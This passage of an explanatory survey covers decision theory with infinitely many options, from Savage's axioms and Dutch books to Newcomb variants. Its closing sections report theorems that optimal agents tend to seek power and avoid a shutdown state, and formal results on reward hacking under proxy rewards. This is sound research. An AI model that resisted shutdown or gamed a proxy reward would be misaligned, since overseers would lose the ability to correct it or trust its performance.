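Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with this axiom, utility must be bounded. If utility has no upper bound, divisibility lets us construct a St Petersburg act f that is better than any single consequence. Improving f on one non-null event gives an act f′, which is strictly better than f by P3. But f is better than every consequence of f′, so the seventh axiom makes f at least as good as f′, which is a contradiction. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes different axioms that construct probability and utility in the same way but allow unbounded utility.

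Savage's probability need only be finitely additive. His main presentation treats every set of states as an event. Wakker (1993) points out in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* that no countably additive probability can then satisfy the axioms under the continuum hypothesis (that no infinite set is larger than the integers but smaller than the real numbers). Wakker also shows that the state space can be countable. For example, the states can be the rational numbers between 0 and 1, with a probability that equals length on each interval and is extended to all subsets. Each rational then has probability zero, although together they have probability 1.

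*Savage Without Monotonicity* describes how, as a consequence, Savage's agent can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better in every state. In Wakker's example, the states are the rationals, listed as q₁, q₂, and so on. One act always pays 0, and the other pays 1/n in state qₙ. The second act is better in every state, but for any k, it pays more than 1/k in only finitely many states. Those states have total probability zero, so the second act's expected utility is also 0. Countable additivity would rule out this case, since a countable union of null events would be null.

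Savage's method also works if only some sets of states are events, as long as countable unions of events are events. The probabilities can then be countably additive, and Abdellaoui and Wakker give the equivalent condition on preferences. Suppose each event in a sequence contains the next, no state is in all of them, and an act f is better than some consequence β. The condition requires that f also be better than an act that gives a good prize on one of those events and β elsewhere, if the event is far enough along the sequence.

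### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

In Jeffrey's theory, preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "I go swimming with friends", rather than to separate acts, states and consequences. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Bolker's axioms require the algebra of propositions to be atomless, meaning that every proposition except the impossible one divides into more specific possible ones. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives an example: the swim may or may not bring on a cramp, and the cramp may or may not lead to drowning. Since the process never ends, no proposition describes a complete possible world, and every utility depends on the probabilities of more specific propositions. The axioms also require preferences to be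 complete, transitive and continuous, and add two conditions for propositions that exclude each other:

1. Averaging: if A is better than B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as either.
2. Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good and C is not. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same must hold for every other proposition in place of C.

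Impartiality provides a test for equal probability. If A and B have utility 0 and C has utility 1, the utility of "A or C" is P(C)/(P(A) + P(C)). This equals the utility of "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable. Divisibility supplies the equally good propositions this test needs and lets us divide them finely enough to compare other probabilities. According to Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, averaging without impartiality allows preferences that no single pair of probability and utility functions can represent.

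In a finite algebra, preferences may give no information about probabilities. With two possible worlds, the only propositions to rank are the first world, the second world, and "one or the other". If the first world is better, averaging puts "one or the other" between the two worlds whatever their probabilities are. A finite version can require that the preferences extend to an atomless algebra, for example by adding propositions about an endless series of coin tosses. The possible extensions then generally give a range of probabilities.

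Even the full theorem doesn't always determine a unique probability. Suppose the proposition that is always true has utility 0. For a constant c, let

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = U(A)/(1 + cU(A)).

If 1 + cU(A) is positive for every A, then P′ is also a probability, and U′ ranks all propositions as U does. For example, suppose A and its negation each have probability ½, with utilities 1 and −1. With c = ½, the new probability of A is ¾, and the new utilities are 2/3 and −2. Both pairs of probability and utility represent the same preferences. If utility is unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, so the probability is unique. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* lists unbounded utility among the extra conditions that ensure uniqueness. Savage's axioms, by contrast, make the probability unique and the utility bounded.

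### Betting arguments

Another argument for the rules of probability uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and an agent buys and sells one-dollar bets at prices equal to its probabilities. If it gives 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.8 to "A or B", it will pay 80 cents for a bet on "A or B" and sell bets on A and B for 70 cents in total. The payouts cancel, so it loses 10 cents. Three bets are enough to exploit any such failure of finite additivity.

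A bookmaker may need infinitely many bets to exploit a failure of countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti considered a lottery with one ticket for each positive integer, all equally likely to win. Each ticket has probability 0, but some ticket is certain to win. The agent pays a dollar for a bet that returns a dollar if any ticket wins. It also gives away, for each ticket, a bet that pays a dollar if that ticket wins. The agent gets its dollar back on the first bet but pays a dollar on the winning ticket, so it is certain to lose a dollar. The loss isn't certain after any finite number of bets, because the winning ticket may be one that nobody has bet on.

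De Finetti rejected this argument. Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* that he thought a sum of fair bets need not be fair, because people dislike risk. He accepted that such sums are fair as an approximation for a few small bets, but not for infinitely many. He also objected that countable additivity rules out treating the tickets alike, because it forces almost all of the probability onto finitely many of them. Bartha (2004) modifies the betting framework in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* so that the lottery is permissible.

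McGee constructed an infinite book that defeats even a countably additive probability. The bets concern tosses of a fair coin, and each has an expected gain of 1:

| First tail | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |

The pattern continues forever, and if tails never comes up, only the loss of 1 on the first bet remains. Richard Pettigrew concludes that vulnerability to infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality.

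In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's book needs stakes that grow without limit. The statistician David Freedman had shown that if the running total of gains and losses must stay within a fixed bound, an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when its probabilities are countably additive. The book against de Finetti's lottery meets this condition, since its running total is always 0 or −1. Lopez-Wild argues that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if the agent could have avoided it, and countably additive agents can avoid every sure loss from books with bounded running totals. This answers McGee, but de Finetti could still refuse to add up infinitely many bets.

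### Failures of conglomerability

Another objection to merely finite additivity needs only two actual bets. A probability is conglomerable for a partition if any interval that contains an event's probability given each cell also contains its overall probability. Howson discusses an example by Lester Dubins in which conglomerability fails. Hypotheses A and B each have probability ½. Under A, a number is drawn from de Finetti's lottery. Under B, the number is n with probability 2^−n. Every n has probability 0 under A and positive probability under B, so by Bayes' theorem, learning the number lowers the probability of A to 0, whatever the number is.

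The agent therefore knows in advance that it will become certain of B, but still gives A probability ½. It will pay 50 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if A is true, then give the bet away once it sees the number. It loses 50 cents for certain, much as Lin loses on her trip. De Finetti could reply that this plan still involves infinitely many possible second bets, even though only one takes place.

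He called such results surprises that we should expect when passing from the finite to the infinite. He also described a better strategy for Dubins's example, which is to bet on B if the number is at most m and on A if it is larger. This is right with probability 1 − 2^−(m+1), so a larger m is always better, whereas always betting on B is right with probability only ½. Howson objects that the first strategy leaves the conflict between the agent's present and future probabilities unexplained.

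Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that, under general conditions, every probability that is finitely but not countably additive fails to be conglomerable for some countable partition. Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable for every countable partition. Howson proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity, that if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This excludes de Finetti's lottery, because each ticket loses with probability 1 but they can't all lose. The rule also resolves Dubins's example. Howson leaves open whether to adopt full countable additivity.

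Conglomerability can fail on uncountable partitions even when probabilities are countably additive. In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, a point chosen uniformly at random on a globe lies within 30° of the equator with probability 1/2, since that band covers half the surface. The great circles through the poles partition the globe, apart from the poles themselves. If we condition on each circle using a strip of constant width, the probability is 1/3 on every circle. De Finetti cited this paradox as an example of the failure.

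## Evidential, causal and updateless decision theory with infinitely many options

An expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by probabilities, and evidential, causal and updateless decision theory use different probabilities as the weights. The difference matters when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Each theory has a different problem when there are infinitely many options.

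### Newcomb's problem with two acts

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, represent what the agent can't see by a hidden state s, which here is whether the opaque box is full. If u(s, a) is the expected utility of act a in state s, the value of a is

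- Σ P(s | a) u(s, a) in evidential theory, and
- Σ P(s) u(s, a) in causal theory.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an evidential value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so evidential theory recommends one box. Causal theory uses the same probability that the box is full for both acts, because neither act can change its contents. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

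Updateless theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates whole policies instead of single acts. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it takes its own observation into account. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, taken from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees their contents before it chooses. Evidential theory, like causal theory, then recommends taking both boxes, since the act is no longer evidence about the contents. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets $1,000. Updateless theory recommends taking only the first box, even if the agent sees that it is empty, and an agent with that policy usually gets $1 million.

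The theory also treats a choice as the output of an algorithm, so that every exact copy of the agent makes the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalize this. We can still study whether a best policy exists by taking the payoff of each policy as given.

### Acts with probability zero

Evidential decision theory can fail even with two acts. *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (Pruss, 2026) points out that a perfectly rational agent that prefers A to B chooses B with probability zero. The expected utility given B is then undefined, but the agent needs it to rule B out by comparing it with A.

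Everitt and colleagues avoid conditioning on actions of probability zero by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein object that conditioning on a very unlikely action can be misleading. If the agent would take the best action only after cosmic rays had damaged its hardware, then taking that action is evidence of damage, which can make the action look bad.

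When the act can be any real number, no model can give every act positive probability, because at most countably many numbers can have positive probability. The same problem arises with only two actions if time is infinite. If the model gives each action probability 1/2 at every step, the probability of following a particular policy for m steps is 2^−m, and the probability of following it forever is zero.

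Everitt and colleagues therefore define two evidential theories for sequences of choices. One conditions only on the next action, while the other conditions on the whole remaining policy and needs a finite lifetime. The two theories can lead to different choices. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it before the agent might meet a kitten. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor, but one that conditions on its whole remaining policy doesn't, because its plan not to pet any kitten is already evidence that it is healthy.

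### Taking any amount from a tray

Suppose a tray holds $1,000 and the agent may take any fraction a of it. The agent also receives an opaque box in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 × (1 − b), where b is the fraction it expected the agent to take. With probability 0.9, b = a. Otherwise, b is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], independently of a. The agent's beliefs about a have a positive density on [0, 1].

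Given a, the natural expected total is

1,000a + 1,000,000 × (0.9(1 − a) + 0.05) = 950,000 − 899,000a.

Evidential theory then recommends taking nothing.

But we can change the conditional probabilities at a single amount. Suppose that if the agent takes exactly $500, the probability is 1 that the predictor expected it to take nothing. Taking $500 is then worth $1,000,500, more than any other amount. Both sets of conditional probabilities fit the agent's beliefs, because taking exactly $500 has probability zero. A similar change could make any amount the best one. Most uses of conditional probability take an average, which isn't affected by changes on a set of probability zero, but a maximum can depend on a single point.

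Requiring the conditional probabilities to vary continuously with a removes this freedom if every interval of amounts has positive probability. At most one set of conditional probabilities then meets the requirement, and here it gives the natural answer. The requirement doesn't help an agent that is certain to take less than $100, since its beliefs don't constrain what taking a larger amount would indicate.

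Continuity also depends on which acts count as close to each other, as in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a covered tray holds $1,000 or $4,000 with equal probability, and the opaque box holds $1 million if the tray is the small one and nothing otherwise. The agent can leave with $600,000, or stay, take nothing from the tray and get whatever is in the box. It expected that, if it stayed, it would take a uniformly random fraction of either tray. Taking nothing is the limit both of taking smaller fractions of the tray and of taking fewer dollars from it, but the two limits give different results. Conditional on taking a tiny fraction, the small tray has probability 1/2, so staying is worth $500,000 and the agent should leave. Conditional on taking a tiny number of dollars, the small tray is four times as probable as the large one, because a dollar is four times as large a fraction of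 it. Staying is then worth $800,000, so the agent should stay.

### Probabilities over causal hypotheses

Causal theory never conditions on the act, so null acts cause no division by zero. It needs two other things instead. The first is a set of causal hypotheses, each of which specifies what would follow from every possible act. The second is a probability distribution P over them. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the value of an act is an integral,

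V(a) = ∫ u(s, a) dP(s),

where u must be measurable in s. In the tray example, the hypotheses are the possible predictions b. The expected contents of the box are the same for every a, so V(a) is 1,000a plus a constant, and the agent should take the whole tray.

The agent's beliefs about its own acts don't supply these hypotheses. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't obvious how to draw a causal graph with the act as a single node, since in an accurate description the act arises from many transistors or neurons.

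Even with hypotheses in hand, a best act may not exist. If the acts form a compact set, u is continuous in a under every hypothesis, and one bound covers all the payoffs, then V is continuous and has a maximum. The bound matters. Let hypothesis n have probability 2^−n and pay

2^n × (1 − a) × (min(1, na) − min(1, (n − 1)a)).

The payoff under each hypothesis is continuous in a, but the payoffs grow without bound as n increases. In the average, the factors 2^n and 2^−n cancel and the differences add up, so V(a) = 1 − a for every positive a, while V(0) = 0. The agent has no best option, because it should take as little as possible without taking nothing, and there is no smallest positive amount.

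### When a best policy exists

As with AIXI, the policies form a compact space if there are finitely many acts and countably many observations. Two policies are close in this space if they choose the same acts for a long initial stretch of a fixed list of the observations. Because the space is compact, a best policy exists if the payoff is continuous, meaning that a policy's choices for the first k observations on the list determine its payoff up to an error that tends to zero as k grows.

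Without predictors, if payoffs are bounded and a single observation precedes a single act, then acts after observations late in an infinite list have little effect on the expected payoff, because those observations have little total probability. A predictor can change this by responding to acts that the agent would take after observations that never occur. Suppose the agent sees the positive integer n with probability 2^−n and may then accept a dollar. A predictor who knows the policy fines the agent $10 if it would accept after infinitely many numbers. No policy is best, because accepting only for numbers up to N earns 1 − 2^−N dollars on average, which increases with N, while always accepting loses $9.

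The payoff can also be discontinuous without any predictor. Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example amounts to a button that pays 1 − 1/n to an agent who presses it on day n, and 0 to one who never does. The policies "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on converge to "never press", because each agrees with it for one day longer than the last. Their payoffs of 0, 1/2, 2/3, ... approach 1, but never pressing pays 0. No policy is best, even though the policy space is compact. Randomising over days doesn't help, because any average of these payoffs is also below 1.

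With a deadline of N days, the best policy is to press on day N. As N grows, these policies converge to never pressing, so the solutions of the finite problems approach one of the worst policies in the infinite problem. Multiplying the payoff for pressing on day n by 0.9^n makes the payoff continuous, and the best policy is then to press on day 4, for a payoff of about 0.49. A maximum exists on a compact space even without full continuity, as long as the payoff never drops at a limit. For instance, if never pressing paid 2, the payoff would be discontinuous, but never pressing would be the best policy.

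When no option is best, an agent can settle for one that is nearly best. Meacham's version permits any act within a small fixed distance of the least upper bound, or any act above some very large value if there is no upper bound. If that distance is 0.001, the agent may press on day 1,000 or later. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne consider someone who may choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life has a least upper bound, they suggest choosing a very large number. If it has none, they think we can only rank the choices, because any threshold would be arbitrary.

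### What measurability adds

If the observation is a real number, a policy must be measurable for its expected payoff to exist. The events that an agent bets on must also be measurable. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a dartboard on which every vertical line is almost entirely black and every horizontal line is almost entirely white. Such a colouring exists if we assume the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. After a random throw, Hansel learns how much of the dart's vertical line is white, and Gretel learns the same about its horizontal line. Hansel can bet on black, to win $1 or lose $2, or take the other side of that bet. Gretel has the same choice with white in place of black. Hansel is almost certain that the dart hit black, and Gretel that it hit white, so they bet on those colours. One wins $1 and the other loses $2, so together they lose $1 on every throw. This could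 not happen if the white region were measurable, because the average white fraction of the vertical lines would then equal that of the horizontal lines, and here the averages are 0 and 1.

Compactness also becomes less useful. The set of all policies is still compact if policies count as close when they agree on finitely many chosen observations, but expected payoff is no longer continuous. Suppose the agent sees a number drawn uniformly from an interval and may then accept a dollar. A policy that accepts for only finitely many values of the number earns nothing on average, yet such policies come arbitrarily close to the policy of always accepting, which earns a dollar.

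If the payoff depends only on the actual observation and act, the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. With finitely many acts and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the policy is measurable whenever the payoffs are. If the acts form a compact metric space and the payoffs are continuous in the act, a selection theorem like the one Kosoy uses for forecasts shows that some optimal policy is measurable.

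If the payoff depends on the whole policy, there may be no best deterministic policy. Suppose a predictor pays 1 minus the largest difference between F(t) and t/2 for any t, where F(t) is the probability that the number is below t and the agent accepts. An agent that accepts and refuses on alternating stripes of width 1/n earns 1 − 1/(2n), so narrower stripes are always better. To earn 1, a deterministic agent would have to accept on exactly half of every interval, but no measurable set contains exactly half of every interval. An agent that tosses a fair coin after every observation earns 1. If two policies count as close when they accept with similar total probability on each interval, the measurable randomised policies form a compact set and this payoff is continuous.

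### Choices that are each right and together wrong

An agent might also have to make infinitely many choices. Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999) describes an agent who starts with no money beside an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the nth offer, the agent can either take one bill from the top, or take 2^(n+1) bills and then return the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which the other party destroys.

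The second option gains more at every offer. It gains $3 instead of $1 at the first, and after ten offers an agent that always chooses it has $4,082 instead of $10. But the agent also returns bill 1 at the first offer, bill 2 at the second, and so on. If it completes infinitely many offers, perhaps because each takes half as long as the one before, it has no bills left, while an agent that always took a single bill has infinitely many.

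The running totals don't determine this outcome, because an agent that returned the highest-numbered bill each time would have the same running totals but end up with infinitely many bills. García Fronti (2008), in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, argues that cardinality and the tracking of items are central to the puzzle. Myron Pulier and Mark Machina had each tried to dissolve it in 2000. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both attempts misunderstood how the puzzle, and infinite sequences of tasks in general, work.

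The best policies in this puzzle are those that choose the second option only finitely many times. They leave the agent with infinitely many bills, while every other policy leaves it with none. The case is hard because the agent doesn't know how many offers it will get. Always choosing the second option is best for any finite number of offers, but it leaves the agent with no bills if there are infinitely many.

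Satan's apple, a decision problem from Arntzenius and colleagues, has no best policy. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Whichever other pieces Eve takes, taking piece 1 makes her better off by 1/2, since one piece never changes whether she takes infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every piece. But if she takes them all, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she would get by taking none.

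Arntzenius and colleagues argue that, if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, "taking piece 1 is better whatever else she takes" does not imply "she should choose a set that includes piece 1". They use the example of choosing an outfit to explain why the inference works in finite cases. If green trousers improve every outfit and there are finitely many outfits, some outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise adding them would improve it. Finiteness is needed only to guarantee that a best outfit exists, so the inference also works for infinitely many choices if the options form a compact space and the payoff is continuous. Eve's options form a compact space, but her payoff is discontinuous because it drops by 10 in the limit.

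### Binding oneself

When the offers come one at a time, Arntzenius and colleagues recommend binding. If Eve can irrevocably commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, she stays in the Garden with nearly all the apple. If she can't, whether she should take a piece depends on how she expects that choice to affect later ones. She should refuse the first piece if taking it would cause her to take all the rest. If she is sure that her choices never influence each other, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece, and they blame the result on her inability to bind herself.

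Arntzenius and colleagues defend this conclusion by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential theorist could disagree, because if the advisers are alike, one adviser's refusal is evidence that the others refuse too. As causal theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues don't count that as a reason to refuse.

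Binding has to be extremely reliable to work. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. She is safe only if the chances of a lapse shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

Meacham's main objection is that adding binding acts changes the problem. If a theory leads Eve to disaster when she can't bind herself, the fact that she would do well if she could is no defence of the theory. He compares binding with randomising in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts him very reliably, waits in the city where he will be. Each city looks worse as soon as he expects to go there. Tossing a coin that Death can't predict would give him a 50% chance of survival, but that doesn't settle what he should do without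 one. Treating binding as willpower doesn't help either, because an agent that always follows standard decision theory can't carry out a plan that later conflicts with the theory.

Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory weakens this defence, because it can save an agent that lacks binding acts. Under this theory, the agent follows the overall strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein describe the proposal as similar to Dai's. The theory has drawbacks of its own. Its evidential version recommends taking a visibly empty box in the transparent Newcomb problem, and it recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar and not drink, even if the alcoholic expects to drink there.

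In Satan's apple, cohesive theory must also accept a nearly best strategy, and Meacham notes that it then permits Eve to stop without requiring it. At piece 1,000 she may follow the strategy of taking 1,000 pieces, at piece 1,001 the strategy of taking 1,001, and so on until she has taken them all. Updateless theory has the same problem if it accepts any nearly best policy. To avoid this, the agent must select the same policy every time it reconsiders. For example, it could check "take the first N pieces" for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use the first that is good enough. With a tolerance of 0.001, Eve takes ten pieces and stops.

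## Theorems about goal-directed agents in finite decision processes

Some theorems describe what agents that choose well have in common. Most of them assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. The agent maximises either its average reward per step or a discounted total, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1.

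A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A decision process with 20 states and 5 actions has 5^20 (about 95 trillion) deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is optimal.

### Power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state A, or right, where it can choose between end states B, C and D. The agent then stays in its end state forever and maximises its average reward, so only the rewards of the four end states matter.

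If going left is strictly better under a reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B moves the highest reward to B, so going right becomes strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so among all the permutations of a given list of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

We can also count directly in this example. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the end states, A gets the highest reward in 6, so going right is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters. The general theorem of Turner and colleagues guarantees only half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses several swaps at once to prove the three-quarters bound for an example of this kind, which shows that more symmetry in the environment gives a stronger tendency.

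A state that the agent can never leave can represent shutdown. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the best average future reward the agent can get from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the power is 1/2 after going left and 3/4 after going right, because these are the expected values of a single draw and of the largest of three draws.

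Now suppose going right leads to infinitely many end states, and the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in some order. The swap still turns every assignment that favours left into one that favours right. But the two sets of assignments are both uncountable and have the same size. Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing the sizes of these sets, so by their definition most reward functions favour right and most also favour left.

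We need a probability distribution over assignments to say what proportion of them favour right. Giving every end state the same chance of the top reward would require a uniform distribution on the integers, which doesn't exist. We could instead draw each state's reward independently from [0, 1]. The swap leaves this distribution unchanged, and going right is better with probability 1, since some state on the right has a higher reward than A. But the rewards on the right come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so the agent has no optimal policy.

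If the end states form a continuum, the answer depends on how we divide it. Suppose the agent can stop anywhere on a one-metre track to the left or a three-metre track to the right. If we divide both tracks into one-centimetre cells with independent random rewards, the best cell is on the right with probability 300/400, or 75%. If we instead make the left cells one millimetre long, the probability falls to 300/1,300, or about 23%. The finite theorem holds on both grids, but most reward functions favour right on the first grid and left on the second. The swap argument extends to any distribution that the swap leaves unchanged, but the claim about "most" reward functions relies on finiteness to determine which distribution to use.

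Counting every permutation equally is a choice, even in the finite case. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others in practice because designers try to specify good rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses this way of defining "most" and argues that the theorem does not establish that artificial agents would pursue their goals catastrophically.

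Later versions weaken the assumption of optimality more than the assumption of finiteness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* covers any decision rule that we can redirect by permuting its parameters, such as choosing at random among the end states whose reward exceeds a threshold. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces the decision process with a more abstract framework. It finds that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so a tendency to pursue power doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. The tendency is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

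### Imperfect rewards

Designers often train an agent on a proxy for the reward they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, even if one ranks two policies as equal and the other doesn't.

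One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, there are eight policies. The rewards are then unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the true reward, which can't outweigh the reward lost by not cleaning another room.

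The same two rewards become hackable if the robot can clean rooms with any probability. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while cleaning only the attic, with probability 1/2, has a value of 1/2 under both. The second policy therefore has a higher proxy value but a lower true value than the first.

The robot's policies are points in a cube, with one coordinate for the probability of cleaning each room. From any point inside the cube, the robot can raise the probability of cleaning the kitchen by 0.02 and lower the probability of cleaning the attic by 0.01, which raises the true value by 0.01 and lowers the proxy value by 0.01. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of the cube, which are too far apart for such a small trade.

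The general argument uses visit counts F(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a), which is linear in F. Policies with the same value under a reward therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for the true and proxy rewards cross at some policy, they divide the space around it into regions, in one of which the true value is higher and the proxy value is lower. A policy set that contains an open set includes policies in that region.

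Skalse and colleagues conclude that on any set of policies containing an open set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant across the policies or both rank all the policies identically. This result still applies when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

With finitely many policies, a reward can be unhackable with respect to the true reward without being equivalent to it. As the true reward is gradually rotated towards its negative, every strict ranking of two policies eventually reverses, but it has to become a tie first. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first moment at which a new tie appears. The reward at that moment is unhackable because it reverses no ranking, and it is not equivalent to the true reward because it makes some unequal policies equal. With infinitely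 many policies there may be no first moment, because new ties can appear after arbitrarily small rotations.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-constant proxy either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

The finite result weakens as the number of policies grows. Suppose the robot first sees an irrelevant integer, drawn uniformly from 1 to N, and a deterministic policy chooses which rooms to clean for each integer. The robot can clean each room with any probability that is a multiple of 1/N. Let the proxy give the kitchen a weight w below 1 and the other rooms a weight of 1. The rewards are unhackable only if w is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 when N is 10 and 0.999 when N is 1,000. If the robot sees a real number instead,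 deterministic policies can produce any probability, and the rewards are hackable for every w below 1.

Skalse and colleagues also show that an infinite policy set can still allow an unhackable proxy if it contains no open set. For instance, if the robot can randomise only over the kitchen, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable again. Hackability depends on whether the agent can make small trades between things that the two rewards value differently.

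Skalse and colleagues leave infinite environments to future work. If we consider all policies, however, a short argument extends the negative result to any number of states, as long as values are finite and the agent can choose between two policies at random before it starts. Suppose policies x and y have the same true value but the proxy prefers x. If the true reward isn't constant, some policy z has a different true value. If z is better, an agent that chooses z with a small enough probability and y otherwise gets a higher true value than x but a lower proxy value. If z is worse, an agent that chooses z with a small enough probability and x otherwise gets a lower true value than y but a higher proxy value. Either way, the rewards are hackable. The same argument works with the rewards exchanged, so unless one reward is constant, an unhackable pair must have the same ties and hence the same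 ranking. The guarantee for deterministic policies, however, does require finiteness.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones, and proposes one based on correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with low proxy value and high true value as a problem, even though training on the proxy would rarely find such a policy. A hackable pair also does not necessarily lead to hacking in practice.

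Similar reversals occur when the reward is right but the agent's model of the transition probabilities is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any policy set containing an open set includes a pair of policies ranked in opposite orders under the model and the true process, unless the two rankings are identical or all policies have equal value under one of them. The proof uses the fact that value in a finite process is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, because it can't rely on value being linear in the transition probabilities. Finite policy sets don't provide a general guarantee against reversals here, and whether the result extends to continuous states is an open question.

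A bound on the size of the reversals is more useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones in total variation. If 1/(1 − γ) is at most 11, then whenever one policy has a higher value than another in the true process but a lower value in the model, at least one of the two differences is at most 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

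### World models

The third theorem concerns what a capable agent must know about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach state s, then be in state s′ at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

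The environment must be finite and communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. It must have at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent sees the state and acts deterministically. For every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

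√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.022.

To extract the estimate, we offer the agent a choice between two bets on the results of repeatedly taking action a in state s. One bet wins if at most r attempts lead to s′, and the other wins if more than r do. The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. With ten attempts and P = 0.3, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38 and the probability of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore changes its bet between r = 2 and r = 3, which reveals the median number of successes and so the approximate value of P.

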